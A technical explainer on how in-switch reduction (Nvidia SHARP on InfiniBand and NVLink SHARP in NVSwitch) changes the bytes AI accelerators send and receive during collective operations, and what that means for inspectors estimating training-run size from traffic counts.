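# Reduction inside network switches and its effect on the bytes AI chips send and receive

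## Why anyone counts bytes between AI chips, and what a ring all-reduce costs

Developers train large AI models on thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as Nvidia GPUs. Each accelerator does a share of the work, and at short intervals they have to add up their results and share the sum. The accelerators usually do the adding themselves, but some network switches can now do it as the data passes through. Nvidia sells this feature as SHARP in its InfiniBand switches and as NVLink SHARP in NVSwitch, the switch that joins GPUs over its NVLink connections. When a switch does the adding, each accelerator sends and receives fewer bytes for the same result.

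This is good news for anyone paying for a network, but less convenient for people who want to judge the size of a training run from the data its chips exchange.

Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, describes two settings in which somebody might want to do that. A government may want to check that companies on its territory follow its rules on training, and countries may want to check each other's compliance with a treaty. In both, the developer might gain from breaking the rule while appearing to comply, so its word is not enough, though regulators mostly have to rely on it. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reviews the EU, US and UK approaches and finds that all of them relied on computing totals that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.

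Hardware is an attractive place to check for large training runs because they are hard to hide there. Shavit starts from the premise that such runs occupy hundreds or thousands of accelerators, with fast links between them, for weeks or months. Shavit's design saves snapshots of the model from chip memory and does not count traffic. Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) come closer to measuring traffic in *Governing Through the Cloud*. They found that cloud companies already record how much bandwidth their customers use between servers, and they list particular communication patterns among the expected signs of a frontier training run. They also warn that a customer could reshape a workload to escape this kind of check, though doing so would probably slow it down. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) calls for a way for auditors to see how many accelerators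 took part in a run.

A meter on the chip could also build on existing hardware. Ansari cites an observation by the research organisation RAND that Nvidia's H100 GPU already has counters for traffic over NVLink and over PCIe, the general-purpose connection inside a server. Those counters are debugging tools that firmware can access, so they are weak evidence against a determined cheat, and Ansari judges that on-chip metering still needs research and development.

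All of this assumes that large training runs will keep needing dense communication, which may change. Ansari cites start-ups that have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents at ordinary internet speeds.

### From a byte count to a model size

An inspector with a trustworthy byte counter would interpret its count using the size of the gradient, the list of adjustments that training computes for the model. A gradient has one value for each parameter (each adjustable number in the model), so its size in bytes is the number of parameters times the bytes per value. When every accelerator holds a full copy of the model, the accelerators must add up their gradients, and the payload, S, is the size of one full gradient.

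*The Life of a Token* (Avesani, Gu and colleagues, 2026) works through the example of a small model resembling GPT-2, with about 128 million parameters and gradients of two bytes per value. The payload, meaning the full set of gradients, is 256 MB. If eight GPUs add up their gradients by the ring method described below, each sends 1.75 times the payload, or 448 MB, every time the model updates. An inspector who measures 448 MB can work backwards, dividing by 1.75 to get the 256 MB payload and then by two bytes per value to get about 128 million parameters.

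The inspector had to know the factor of 1.75 already, because a byte counter doesn't measure it. Avesani and colleagues stress that the traffic an array causes depends on the method of adding as well as the array's size. In the crudest method, every GPU sends its whole array to each of the other seven, for a total of 1,792 MB per GPU. An inspector who still divided by 1.75 would estimate that the model has 512 million parameters, four times the actual number.

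The inspector also cannot look the method up once and rely on it for the rest of the run. *Demystifying NCCL* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, chooses a method for each operation according to message size, the layout of the machine and other factors.

Overheads also make the count less accurate, though usually by less. For large transfers, Avesani and colleagues estimate that they add roughly 5 to 10% to the bytes sent on PCIe and a few percent on the networks between servers. The overhead can be much larger for small messages. One NCCL mode, reserved for small messages, attaches a four-byte flag to every four bytes of data, which doubles the bytes on the link.

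### Three operations, and where training uses them

An all-reduce starts with an array on each accelerator in a group and ends with every accelerator holding the element-by-element sum of the arrays. If four accelerators have 3, 5, 1 and 2 in the first position, all four finish with 11 in that position.

An all-reduce can be split into two steps, a reduce-scatter followed by an all-gather. In a reduce-scatter, the group adds up its arrays, but each accelerator ends up with only one slice of the sum. In an all-gather, each accelerator starts with one slice, and the group shares the slices until every accelerator has all of them. Throughout, S means the full array, even when describing only one of the two steps, and N is the number of accelerators in the group.

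How often these operations run, and on what, depends on how the developer has divided up the work.

In data parallelism, each accelerator has a copy of the model and works on different training examples. The copies must stay identical, so the accelerators run an all-reduce on the gradients before each update. The payload is as large as the model, but the operation is fairly infrequent.

Sharded training saves memory by having each accelerator permanently store only a slice of the model. An all-gather assembles a layer's parameters shortly before the accelerators need them, and a reduce-scatter later gives each accelerator the summed gradient for its own slice. The payloads still scale with the size of the model, but the two halves of the all-reduce now occur separately.

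Tensor parallelism divides the arithmetic inside each layer of the model among accelerators, which then add up activations, the intermediate results of the calculation. The payload of each all-reduce is the number of text sequences in the batch multiplied by their length, the width of the model and the bytes per value, so it does not depend directly on the number of parameters. In the example of Avesani and colleagues, this is 32 × 1,024 × 768 × 2 bytes, or about 50 MB. A basic implementation performs four such all-reduces per layer for each batch, two on the way forward through the model and two on the way back. With 12 layers, this makes 48 all-reduces and about 2.4 GB of payload per batch, compared with 256 MB per update for the gradients of the same model under data parallelism.

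Developers also cut models into consecutive blocks of layers (pipeline parallelism). Each block simply hands its activations to the next, and nobody adds anything.

Real training runs mix these, so each accelerator belongs to several groups at once. AMD's *NCCL/RCCL collective operations guide* gives the example of one group for tensor-parallel members and another for data-parallel members. N can therefore differ between kinds of traffic on the same chip. The inspector can estimate model size from one chip's byte total only after separating the gradient traffic from the rest and finding out how many chips share a copy of the model. Doubling the length of the training texts doubles the tensor-parallel bytes per batch without changing the model's size. And if 64 accelerators share one copy evenly, each synchronises only a 64th of the gradient.

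### A ring all-reduce on four accelerators

In a ring of four accelerators, A sends only to B, B to C, C to D, and D back to A. Each cuts its array into four equal slices, numbered 1 to 4. In every step, each accelerator sends one slice to the next accelerator and receives one from the previous one. The letters in brackets show which accelerators' values a slice already includes.

| Step | A sends to B | B sends to C | C sends to D | D sends to A |
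|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | slice 1 (A) | slice 2 (B) | slice 3 (C) | slice 4 (D) |
| 2 | slice 4 (D+A) | slice 1 (A+B) | slice 2 (B+C) | slice 3 (C+D) |
| 3 | slice 3 (C+D+A) | slice 4 (D+A+B) | slice 1 (A+B+C) | slice 2 (B+C+D) |
| 4 | slice 2 (all) | slice 3 (all) | slice 4 (all) | slice 1 (all) |
| 5 | slice 1 (all) | slice 2 (all) | slice 3 (all) | slice 4 (all) |
| 6 | slice 4 (all) | slice 1 (all) | slice 2 (all) | slice 3 (all) |

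Steps 1 to 3 are the reduce-scatter. When an accelerator receives a slice, it adds its own numbers and sends the result on in the next step. For example, A sends slice 1 to B in step 1, B adds its numbers and sends the result to C in step 2, and C does the same and sends it to D in step 3. D then adds its own numbers to complete the sum of slice 1. By then, A has the finished sum of slice 2, B has slice 3 and C has slice 4.

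Steps 4 to 6 are the all-gather. The finished slices travel round the circle again, and this time the accelerators only store and forward them.

Each accelerator has sent six slices of S/4 bytes, which is 1.5S, and has received six slices, also 1.5S. With N accelerators there are N slices of S/N bytes and N−1 steps in each half. Each accelerator therefore sends

2 × (N−1) × S/N = 2S(N−1)/N

bytes and receives the same number. Either half on its own costs S(N−1)/N in each direction.

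Dividing the bytes an accelerator sends in one operation by the payload gives its traffic factor for sending, and the bytes it receives give a second factor for receiving. In a ring the two are equal:

| Group size N | Ring all-reduce | Ring reduce-scatter or all-gather |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 1.75 | 0.875 |
| 72 | 1.97 | 0.986 |

The factor for the all-reduce climbs quickly as the group grows, then flattens out just below 2. This helps the inspector estimate the payload, since confusing a group of 8 with a group of 72 changes the estimate by only about 13%. But it also means the inspector can learn almost nothing about how many accelerators took part from a ring's byte count per operation.

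NCCL's other classic method arranges the accelerators in a tree. Sums travel up to the root and the result travels back down. Avesani and colleagues show that the total traffic, and so the average per accelerator, is the same as for a ring, but individual accelerators send different amounts. An accelerator at the edge of the tree has one connection and sends S, while one in the interior with two branches below it sends 3S (S upwards and 2S downwards). A byte count taken on a single chip therefore depends heavily on the chip's position. NCCL reduces this imbalance by using two trees, each handling half the array. As Hu and colleagues explain, no accelerator is in the interior of both trees, so most send about 2S.

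### Why endpoints cannot do better, and a switch can

Patarasuk and Yuan proved in *Bandwidth Optimal All-reduce Algorithms for Clusters of Workstations* that a ring all-reduce sends the minimum number of bytes. They used induction, removing one participant at a time, but a shorter argument gives the same result.

Suppose each of N accelerators holds one number and needs the total, and messages are sent one at a time. By the time the first accelerator has everything it needs to compute the total, each of the others must have sent at least one message, or its number would be missing. That makes at least N−1 messages. Each message goes to one recipient, so no other accelerator has everything it needs yet, and each of the remaining N−1 must still receive at least one more message. The minimum is therefore 2(N−1) messages for each number, or 2S(N−1) bytes for an array of S bytes. If only the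 accelerators send data, at least one of them must send at least 1/N of that, or 2S(N−1)/N bytes. The proof assumes that the data isn't compressed and that the numbers in the array are independent.

Zhao and Krishnamurthy (2023), in *Bandwidth Optimal Pipeline Schedule for Collective Communication*, restate the result as two separate claims: some participant must send at least 2S(N−1)/N, and some participant must receive at least that much. Both claims concern the busiest participant, and others can send and receive less, like the accelerators at the edge of a tree.

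With a switch in the middle that can add, each accelerator sends its array to the switch once, and the switch adds the arrays and sends the sum back to each accelerator once. That takes 2N messages per number, two more than the minimum, which is consistent with the proof. But the division by N no longer applies, because the switch is an additional sender and sends half the messages. Each accelerator sends S bytes and receives S bytes, so both factors fall to 1.

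*Flare* (De Sensi, Di Girolamo and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a twofold reduction in transmitted data, which is the limit for large groups. Two accelerators save nothing, because their ring factor is already 1, and eight save 43%. The inspector from the earlier example would now read 256 MB per GPU. Dividing by 1.75 as before would give a payload of 146 MB and a model with 73 million parameters, when it has 128 million.

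Zhao and Krishnamurthy also find, in a mathematical model, that switches that can copy or add data bring no gain in bandwidth for all-gather and reduce-scatter. This looks at odds with the result above, but they are measuring time, not bytes sent. In an all-gather through one switch that can copy, each accelerator sends its own slice once, S/N bytes, and the switch distributes the copies. Each accelerator must still receive the other N−1 slices, so its incoming link carries as much data as before and the operation takes just as long. However, each accelerator sends fewer bytes. With eight accelerators, each sends 0.125S, where a ring would need 0.875S.

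A meter therefore has to count sent and received bytes separately. In that all-gather, an inspector could calculate the payload correctly from the received bytes alone, without knowing that a switch was involved, but applying the ring factor to the sent bytes alone would give an estimate seven times too low. In a reduce-scatter through an adding switch, the imbalance is reversed, because each accelerator sends all or nearly all of its array and receives a single finished slice. A counter that combined both directions would hide the difference between them, which is one of the few signs on the chip itself that a switch is performing part of the operation.

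Nvidia's benchmark program for NCCL also uses ring factors to calculate a "bus bandwidth", which is easily mistaken for a measurement. A reply in the forum thread *What is the busBW in nccl-tests?* explains that the program divides the payload by the time the operation took, then multiplies by a fixed factor, which is 2(N−1)/N for an all-reduce and (N−1)/N for a reduce-scatter or an all-gather. AWS's documentation for its own AI chips derives the all-gather factor by counting the slices each chip transfers. The factor is included so that the result can be compared with the hardware's rated speed. If a switch did the adding, the formula would still count ring traffic, including bytes that never crossed the accelerator's link.

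## How InfiniBand switches add up data with SHARP

A single switch that can add would cut each accelerator's traffic to S bytes sent and S bytes received, but a large cluster has far more accelerators than a switch has ports. The Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) therefore divides the addition among many switches. Mellanox, a network company now part of Nvidia, introduced it in 2016 for InfiniBand, a type of network common in supercomputers and AI clusters.

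### The reduction tree

SHARP arranges the machines in an operation as a tree, with servers, or hosts, as the leaves and switches in the levels above. Each switch that does some of the adding contains an aggregation node, a circuit that sums arrays. A node collects one array from each of its children, adds them position by position, and passes a single array of the same size to its parent (Graham, Bureddy and colleagues, *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation Protocol (SHArP)*, 2016). The node at the top, the root, completes the sum. The result then travels back down, with each node sending one copy to each child.

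Suppose four hosts hold 3, 5, 1 and 2 in the first position, with the first two hosts on one switch and the last two on another. The first switch sends 8 to the root switch, the second sends 3, and the root adds these to get 11. The root sends 11 back to both switches, and each switch copies it to its two hosts.

Management software sets up the trees when the network starts, and each job later forms a group from the hosts it uses. If those hosts all connect to the same switch, the group's tree ends there and no data travels further up. Processes on the same host combine their arrays before sending anything, so N in this section means the number of hosts.

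Graham and colleagues calculate that a network of 36-port switches cuts the volume of data by a factor of up to 18 at each level of the tree, compared with forwarding every array to the next level. Half of each switch's ports face down, so 18 arrays arrive from below and one leaves. The saving over a ring is much smaller, because a well-designed ring never forwards all 18 arrays.

### Small messages and large ones

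The first version of SHARP served scientific programs that often add up a few numbers and need the answer quickly. In tests by Graham and colleagues on 128 hosts, an all-reduce of eight bytes took 2.83 microseconds with SHARP and 6.01 without it. The switch could handle at most 256 bytes per message, so software had to cut longer arrays into pieces. SHARP was still faster at 4,096 bytes (14.48 microseconds against 46.93), but the 256 MB gradient in the earlier example would need about a million pieces.

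In this low-latency mode, switches can deliver a result fastest by multicast, copying one message to every member of the group. *Towards A Data Centric System Architecture* (2017) reports that multicast cut the time for an eight-byte all-reduce by 16%. Because InfiniBand multicast can lose packets, the switches also sent each result over a reliable connection. A host therefore sent S bytes but received 2S, slightly more than in a ring. Nvidia's current SHARP library leaves multicast delivery off by default, so a host should receive only S bytes.

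Training depends on the second mode, streaming aggregation, which Graham, Levi and colleagues presented in *Scalable Hierarchical Aggregation and Reduction Protocol (SHARP) Streaming-Aggregation Hardware Design and Evaluation* (2020). In this mode the switch adds packets as they arrive, nearly as fast as the links can carry them. A chain of small adders inside the switch takes in data from the ports and passes a running sum along. The switch can send back the first part of the result while the hosts are still sending the rest of their arrays.

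If one host is late, the switch has to hold the other hosts' data until that host's data arrives. Buffer space is scarce and different jobs share it, so a slow job could block the others. SHARP therefore makes a group lock its tree before sending any data. Each member sends a lock request up a companion tree, which has the same layout but runs in low-latency mode. If another group already holds one of the switches, the root sends back a refusal and the switches release whatever they had locked. A group can lock the tree for a set number of operations or for the life of the job. Locking takes about as long as making all the hosts wait for each other once.

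For large arrays, sending every result twice would halve the usable bandwidth. Streaming aggregation therefore uses only reliable connections, in which the hardware detects lost packets and sends them again. On the way down the tree, each switch sends a separate copy to each child over a reliable connection. If an operation fails, SHARP notifies the hosts and takes down the affected tree. The job can then set up SHARP again or return to adding on the hosts. Adding on the hosts would raise the job's traffic factor from 1 to nearly 2 partway through the run.

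### Bytes on each link

As with a single adding switch, each host in a streaming all-reduce sends S bytes and receives S, however many levels the tree has. Compared with the ring's 2S(N−1)/N, the share of bytes that SHARP saves is

1 − N/(2(N−1)) = (N−2)/(2(N−1)).

| Hosts (N) | Ring, each direction | SHARP, each direction | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | S | 0% |
| 4 | 1.5S | S | 33% |
| 8 | 1.75S | S | 43% |
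| 16 | 1.875S | S | 47% |
| 64 | 1.97S | S | 49% |
| 1,024 | 1.998S | S | 49.95% |

Nvidia advertises that moving these operations into the switches cuts the transferred data by half, which is accurate only for large groups.

SHARP makes the same saving on the connections between switches. The main test system in the 2020 paper had 64 hosts, 16 on each of four lower switches, and one upper switch joining the four. With SHARP, each lower switch sends one summed array up and receives one result back, so its connection to the upper switch (the uplink) carries S bytes each way. In a well-placed ring, data passes through all 16 hosts on one switch before moving to the next switch. Only one host per switch then sends across the uplink and only one receives, so the uplink carries 1.97S each way, the same as a host's own link.

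| Link | Number of links | Well-placed ring, each direction | SHARP, each direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host to lower switch | 64 | 1.97S | S |
| Lower switch to upper switch | 4 | 1.97S | S |
| Total over all links, both directions | 68 | 268S | 136S |

A badly placed ring puts far more traffic on the uplink. If every host's neighbour in the ring is on a different switch, all 16 hosts send across the uplink, which then carries 31.5S each way. Each host link still carries 1.97S, so measuring traffic at a host would not reveal the bad placement.

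Host-based methods can also put less traffic on the uplinks than the well-placed ring does. The 16 hosts on a switch can first run a reduce-scatter among themselves, then add up their slices with the matching hosts on the other switches, and then share the results locally. Each host still sends 1.97S in total, but each uplink carries only 2S(L−1)/L, where L is the number of lower switches. With four lower switches that is 1.5S, and with two it is S, the same as SHARP. The rule that SHARP halves traffic is therefore safer for host links than for uplinks.

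Real networks usually have several parallel cables from each lower switch to the level above. A tree gives each switch only one parent, so one tree's traffic should concentrate on one of these cables. A counter on a neighboring cable could record none of the operation's traffic.

Comparing the bytes a switch takes in with the bytes it sends out over a whole all-reduce doesn't show whether it is adding, because the two totals are equal either way. With SHARP, a lower switch in the example receives 16S from its hosts and passes S up, then receives S from above and sends 16S down to its hosts, for a total of 17S in and 17S out. With the ring, both totals are 33.5S.

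The bytes entering and leaving a switch no longer balance if the job runs only one half of an all-reduce. In a reduce-scatter, the simplest tree method brings 16.25S into each lower switch (16S from its hosts and a quarter of the finished array from above), and the switch sends out only 1.25S. An all-gather reverses these numbers, so running the two equally often restores the balance. An implementation may also move more bytes than it needs to. In 2016, when a program asked for the sum to go to only one host, the SHARP software ran a full all-reduce and the other hosts discarded the result.

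### The 2020 tests

Graham and colleagues measured how long streaming aggregation took; the byte counts above are derived from its design. On the 64-host system, they compared SHARP with a host-based method that runs a reduce-scatter and then an all-gather, and with plain transfers between two machines. They calculated bandwidth by dividing the payload by the time taken, without the ring factor that Nvidia's NCCL benchmark applies.

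SHARP reached about 96% of the bandwidth of a plain transfer. It was about twice as fast as the host-based method for 4 KB messages and 4.8 times as fast for 256 MB messages. The servers' internal connections limited this system to just over 100 gigabits per second (Gb/s), half of what the network could carry. The team therefore also tested SHARP on an eight-node cluster with faster servers, where it peaked at 190 Gb/s, about 95% of the network's bandwidth and roughly 4.5 times the host-based result.

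Halving the bytes can at most double the speed if both methods keep the links full, so most of the speedup must have another cause. On the eight-node cluster, the host-based method processed about 43 Gb/s of payload. Assuming all eight nodes took part, each sent 1.75 bytes per byte of payload, or about 75 Gb/s, which left most of its 200 Gb/s link idle.

The gains for whole programs were smaller, because programs do much more than add up arrays. DL-Poly, which simulates molecules, ran up to 4% faster. On 24 nodes, its large all-reduces took 4.73 seconds instead of 6.85, in a run of about 45 seconds. Training a translation model in the machine-learning library PyTorch, on four hosts with eight GPUs, was about 10% faster than with NCCL's ring when each host used one network card, and 3.7% faster when each used two.

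The paper's headline gain of 18% for PyTorch comes from two other models, trained on 24 and 32 Nvidia servers, which the paper mentions only briefly. Its closing summary gives different maximum gains, 7% for DL-Poly and 10% for PyTorch, but the detailed DL-Poly results support the 4% figure.

These numbers are mainly of historical interest. The GPUs were Nvidia V100s, which are several generations old, and the network ran at a quarter of the speed of Nvidia's newest InfiniBand switches.

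### From the first generation to the fourth

Nvidia counts four generations of SHARP, each tied to a generation of switches:

| Generation | Switches | Speed per port | Main addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Switch-IB 2 | 100 Gb/s | Small messages |
| 2 | Quantum | 200 Gb/s | Large messages, for one AI job at a time |
| 3 | Quantum-2 | 400 Gb/s | Large messages, for several AI jobs at once |
| 4 | Quantum-X800 | 800 Gb/s | 8-bit floating point and more operations |

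For the second generation, Nvidia reports that doubling all-reduce bandwidth made training of the language model BERT 17% faster in a 2021 benchmark.

Nvidia's September 2026 datasheet for the Quantum-X800 describes networks of up to 10,368 network cards with two levels of switches. In 2020, Graham and colleagues expected a network of that size to need three levels of 40-port switches. A flatter tree has fewer links, but each link still carries S in each direction.

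Later versions of SHARP also support more number formats. The first generation handled 32-bit and 64-bit numbers, while AI training mostly uses shorter ones. Nvidia says the current software library also accepts 16-bit integers, 16-bit floating-point numbers, bfloat16 (another 16-bit format) and 8-bit integers. The datasheet lists 8-bit floating point (FP8) for the fourth generation, but the library's list of formats does not yet include it. The format affects the byte count as well as the accuracy. If a job converted 8-bit values to 16 bits so that an older switch could add them, it would double its payload and lose the whole saving.

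The library's operations now include the all-reduce, the reduce-scatter, the all-gather, a sum delivered to one member and a broadcast from one member to all. Nvidia's datasheet presents the reduce-scatter as new in the fourth generation, but according to Nvidia's *Changes and New Features*, a software release had already added both the reduce-scatter and the all-gather, for use with NCCL 2.20 or later. Large language models are now often trained with these two operations, which are the two halves of an all-reduce, run separately. Nvidia's *Enabling Fast Inference and Resilient Training with NCCL 2.27* explains that developers prefer them to the all-reduce because they make it easier to communicate and compute at the same time. NCCL 2.27 can run both with SHARP in combination with NVLink SHARP, the equivalent feature inside NVSwitch.

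### Which jobs get to use it

The number of trees a network can hold is much larger than the number that can stream data at once. Nvidia's *General Information* page for SHARP gives these current limits:

| Switch | Trees in the network | Streaming trees active at once |
|---|---|---|
| Quantum | 126 (63 of them streaming) | One per switch |
| Quantum-2 | 1,023 (511 of them streaming) | One per port |

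The page lists no such limits for the Quantum-X800. It does restrict SHARP on these switches to the Q34xx-RA models, although the datasheet advertises the feature for the whole family.

Other documents give a limit of two. Graham and colleagues wrote in 2020 that a switch could work on two trees at a time, and Nvidia's *NCCL-RDMA-SHARP Plugins* still gives two as the maximum for its switches in general. An older Nvidia manual explains the difference, at least for the Quantum. The switch allowed one streaming flow by default, for best performance, and customers could ask Nvidia support to enable a second. The Quantum-2's limit of one per port is far looser, since two jobs can stream through the same switch as long as they use different ports.

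By default, a job using streaming aggregation also requires an exclusive lock on its tree. De Sensi and colleagues write that in this kind of system, if a switch has no room for another operation, the network's manager can look for a tree that avoids the switch or refuse the request. After a refusal, the hosts add the data themselves. The same training job could therefore produce nearly twice as many bytes per host when the network is busy as when it is quiet.

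Operators also have to switch SHARP on. Streaming aggregation is off by default in Nvidia's library, and NCCL needs a plugin and a setting to use it. Nvidia supports streaming aggregation for only one NCCL group in a job. If a job has separate groups for data parallelism and tensor parallelism, only one of them can use it, so an accelerator may have a factor of 1 for some of its traffic and nearly 2 for the rest.

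A server with several network cards runs a separate stream through each card. Nvidia requires operators to connect the first card of every server to the same lower switch, the second card to another, and so on. If all of a server's cards led to one Quantum switch, their streams would compete for its single active tree.

An operator may have good reason not to use SHARP. *Operating Multi-Node Full Fine-Tuning on NVIDIA B300* (2026) describes training on 16 GPUs in two servers joined by InfiniBand. The network's management software had allotted SHARP no resources, and the team left it that way. Most of the communication already took place while the GPUs were computing, so the team estimated that SHARP could save at most about 1% of the running time, though they expected it to help more in larger clusters. An inspector therefore can't assume that the switches add up data just because the equipment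 list includes InfiniBand.

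## How NVSwitch adds up data with NVLink SHARP

Nvidia's NCCL library enables NVLink SHARP (NVLS) by default on hardware that supports it, according to Nvidia's documentation, whereas operators have to turn on SHARP for InfiniBand. NVLS requires a third-generation or later NVSwitch. These switches arrived with the H100 GPU in 2022 and connect the eight GPUs of a typical server, or all 72 in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack. Inspectors are therefore likely to find reduction inside the switch more often on NVLink than on InfiniBand.

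NVLink SHARP (NVLS) works differently from SHARP on InfiniBand, where the hosts send their arrays and the switches add them and return the result. With NVLS, the GPUs control the operation, and each finished sum passes through one GPU before the others receive it. This extra trip raises the traffic factor for an all-reduce across N GPUs from 1 to (N+1)/N, which for two GPUs is higher than a ring's.

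### How the GPUs direct the switch

NVLS relies on multicast memory addresses. *ParallelKittens* (2025) describes how each GPU reserves a block of its own memory, and software then links the blocks into a "multicast object". Each GPU then has two addresses for its block. The ordinary address reaches only its own memory. The multicast address refers to the same position in every GPU's block, and NVSwitch handles any access to it. If a GPU writes to a multicast address, the switch copies the value to all the GPUs. If a GPU uses a load-and-reduce instruction on that address, the switch reads the values at that position from all the GPUs and returns their sum.

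*A Switch-Centric In-Network Architecture for Accelerating LLM Inference in Shared-Memory Network* (Jiang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes an all-reduce built from these two instructions. The software cuts the array into N slices and assigns one to each GPU. Suppose four GPUs hold 3, 5, 1 and 2 in the array's first position, and GPU A is responsible for the slice containing it.

1. The GPUs wait until all of them have their data ready.
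2. A sends a load-and-reduce request to the switch, which forwards it to all four GPUs, including A. Their memories reply with 3, 5, 1 and 2. The switch adds the replies and returns 11 to A.
3. A sends 11 back to the switch with a multicast store, and the switch writes it into the memory of all four GPUs, again including A.
4. The GPUs wait until every write has arrived.

Meanwhile, the other GPUs do the same for their own slices. *NVLink SHARP*, a walk-through of NCCL's source code, shows the library loading 16 bytes per instruction when it adds up 32-bit numbers. The 256 MB gradient in the earlier example would therefore take 16 million load-and-reduce instructions, shared among the GPUs.

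Issuing NVLS instructions keeps part of each GPU busy, but a smaller part than a ring does. Nvidia reports that ring methods can occupy 16 or more of a GPU's streaming multiprocessors, the units that do its calculations, while NVLS combined with SHARP needs six or fewer. Six is about 5% of the units on an H100.

Other software besides NCCL can use these instructions. The machine-learning library PyTorch has exposed them since version 2.6 (Gond, Kwatra and Ramjee, 2025, *TokenWeave*), and Hwang, Jangda and colleagues (2026, *MSCCL++*) built them into Microsoft's communication library. Disabling NVLS in NCCL therefore doesn't necessarily stop the switch from adding up data.

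### Bytes in each phase

In the load-and-reduce phase, each GPU sends its values for all N slices, a total of S bytes, because every GPU requests one slice and the switch collects that slice from all of them. Each GPU receives only the sum for the slice it requested, which is S/N bytes. In the multicast phase, it sends that summed slice (S/N bytes) and receives all N summed slices (S bytes).

| Phase | Each GPU sends | Each GPU receives |
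|---|---|---|
| Load and reduce | S | S/N |
| Multicast store | S/N | S |
| Whole all-reduce | S(N+1)/N | S(N+1)/N |

These figures are derived from the mechanism rather than read from counters, but two other descriptions of NVLS lead to the same total. *NVLink SHARP* explains that when NCCL plans an operation, it reserves twice as much bandwidth for the GPU responsible for a slice as for the others. Each GPU is responsible for one slice, which crosses its link twice in each direction. The other N−1 slices cross once in each direction, so each GPU sends N+1 slices of S/N bytes and receives the same amount.

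Nvidia's *Upgrading Multi-GPU Interconnectivity with the Third-Generation NVIDIA NVSwitch* (2022) counts 2N+2 read and write operations at each GPU's connection. If each operation moves one slice, this is again N+1 slices in each direction.

The formula counts only the data, but requests, packet headers and acknowledgements also use link bandwidth. Jiang and colleagues modelled NVLink with 16-byte headers on packets carrying up to 128 bytes of data, and with requests and acknowledgements of 16 bytes each. In their model, a link could carry 450 GB/s in each direction, of which at most 360 GB/s was data. A counter that included all traffic on such a link could read about 25% higher than the formula.

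The switches receive and send equal amounts of data over a whole all-reduce, as they do with SHARP. With eight GPUs, that amount is 9S in each direction. An H100 server divides this traffic among four NVSwitch chips, each connected to all eight GPUs, so a counter on one chip would record about a quarter of it.

### Breaking even at three GPUs

A ring all-reduce costs 2S(N−1)/N in each direction. The share of bytes that NVLS saves is therefore

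1 − (N+1)/(2(N−1)) = (N−3)/(2(N−1)).

| GPUs (N) | Ring, each direction | NVLS, each direction | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | S | 1.5S | +50% |
| 3 | 1.333S | 1.333S | 0% |
| 4 | 1.5S | 1.25S | −17% |
| 8 | 1.75S | 1.125S | −36% |
| 16 | 1.875S | 1.063S | −43% |
| 72 | 1.972S | 1.014S | −49% |

NVLS does badly in small groups because the GPUs no longer add anything themselves. In a ring, a GPU adds its own numbers to a slice as the slice passes through, so those numbers never cross a link on their own. With NVLS, a GPU sends its values to the switch even for the slice it is responsible for, then later sends the finished slice to the switch and receives it back. With two GPUs, this overhead outweighs the saving. According to *NVLink SHARP*, NCCL doesn't use NVLS for groups of two, so the first row is mainly theoretical.

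As with SHARP, the saving approaches half only in large groups. In the standard eight-GPU server, it is just over a third. For the model with 128 million parameters in the earlier example, the inspector would now read 288 MB per GPU. From that reading, the inspector would estimate 82 million parameters using the ring factor of 1.75, or 144 million if they assumed that the switch works like SHARP, with a factor of 1.

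Nvidia describes the 2N+2 operations needed with NVLS as approximately half of the 4N needed without it. With eight GPUs, this is 18 instead of 32, a cut of 44%. But a ring moves only 4(N−1) slices in and out of each GPU, or 28 with eight GPUs, so the cut compared with a ring is 36%.

Nvidia appears to use the same rounding when it claims that an eight-GPU H100 server has three times the reduction bandwidth of its predecessor. The links are 1.5 times as fast, and halving the bytes would double the improvement to three times. With the exact byte counts for eight GPUs, the improvement is 1.5 × 1.75/1.125, or about 2.3 times.

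### Reduce-scatter and all-gather on their own

In an all-reduce with NVLS, chips send as many bytes as they receive only because the imbalances of the two phases cancel out. A job that runs just one phase is still imbalanced. A reduce-scatter has the same traffic in each direction as the load-and-reduce phase, and an all-gather has the same traffic as the multicast phase.

A step of sharded training commonly includes two all-gathers of the parameters, one before the forward pass and one before the backward pass, and a reduce-scatter of the gradients. Assuming that parameters and gradients use the same number of bytes per value, one such step on eight GPUs costs each of them:

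| Operation | Ring, each direction | NVLS, sent | NVLS, received |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-gather before the forward pass | 0.875S | 0.125S | S |
| All-gather before the backward pass | 0.875S | 0.125S | S |
| Reduce-scatter of gradients | 0.875S | S | 0.125S |
| Whole step | 2.625S | 1.25S | 2.125S |

These numbers are also derivations. NVLS reduces the total bytes sent and received by 36%, the same as in an all-reduce, but it reduces sent bytes by 52% and received bytes by only 19%. The later section on corrections discusses whether an inspector can use this gap to detect that a switch is adding up data.

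The busier direction carries slightly more data than in a ring, S instead of 0.875S, because a GPU's own slice also passes through the switch. By this count, NVLS should be a little slower than a perfect ring for either operation, which is consistent with Zhao and Krishnamurthy's finding that switches don't increase bandwidth for these operations. NVLS still leaves more of the GPU free for other work and takes fewer steps.

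Splitting an all-reduce into a reduce-scatter and an all-gather should therefore take longer with NVLS, but not with a ring. When the two phases overlap, one mostly uses the outgoing link while the other mostly uses the incoming one, and each direction carries 1.125S in total. When they run one after the other, the busier direction carries S in each phase, for a total of 2S. Gond and colleagues found that on eight H100s, a separate reduce-scatter and all-gather could take over 50% longer than a single all-reduce. The difference in bytes could plausibly explain this, along with the overhead of starting two operations instead of one.

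Software can also use the switch only for the multicast step of an all-reduce and leave the adding to the GPUs. Nvidia's MultiShot method, for running trained language models, works this way. The GPUs exchange slices directly, and each GPU adds up one slice and multicasts the result through the switch. With eight GPUs, each sends 0.875S in the exchange and 0.125S in the multicast, for a total of S. It receives 0.875S in the exchange and the full result, S, in the multicast, for a total of 1.875S. Each GPU therefore sends about as much as with SHARP and receives about as much as in a ring.

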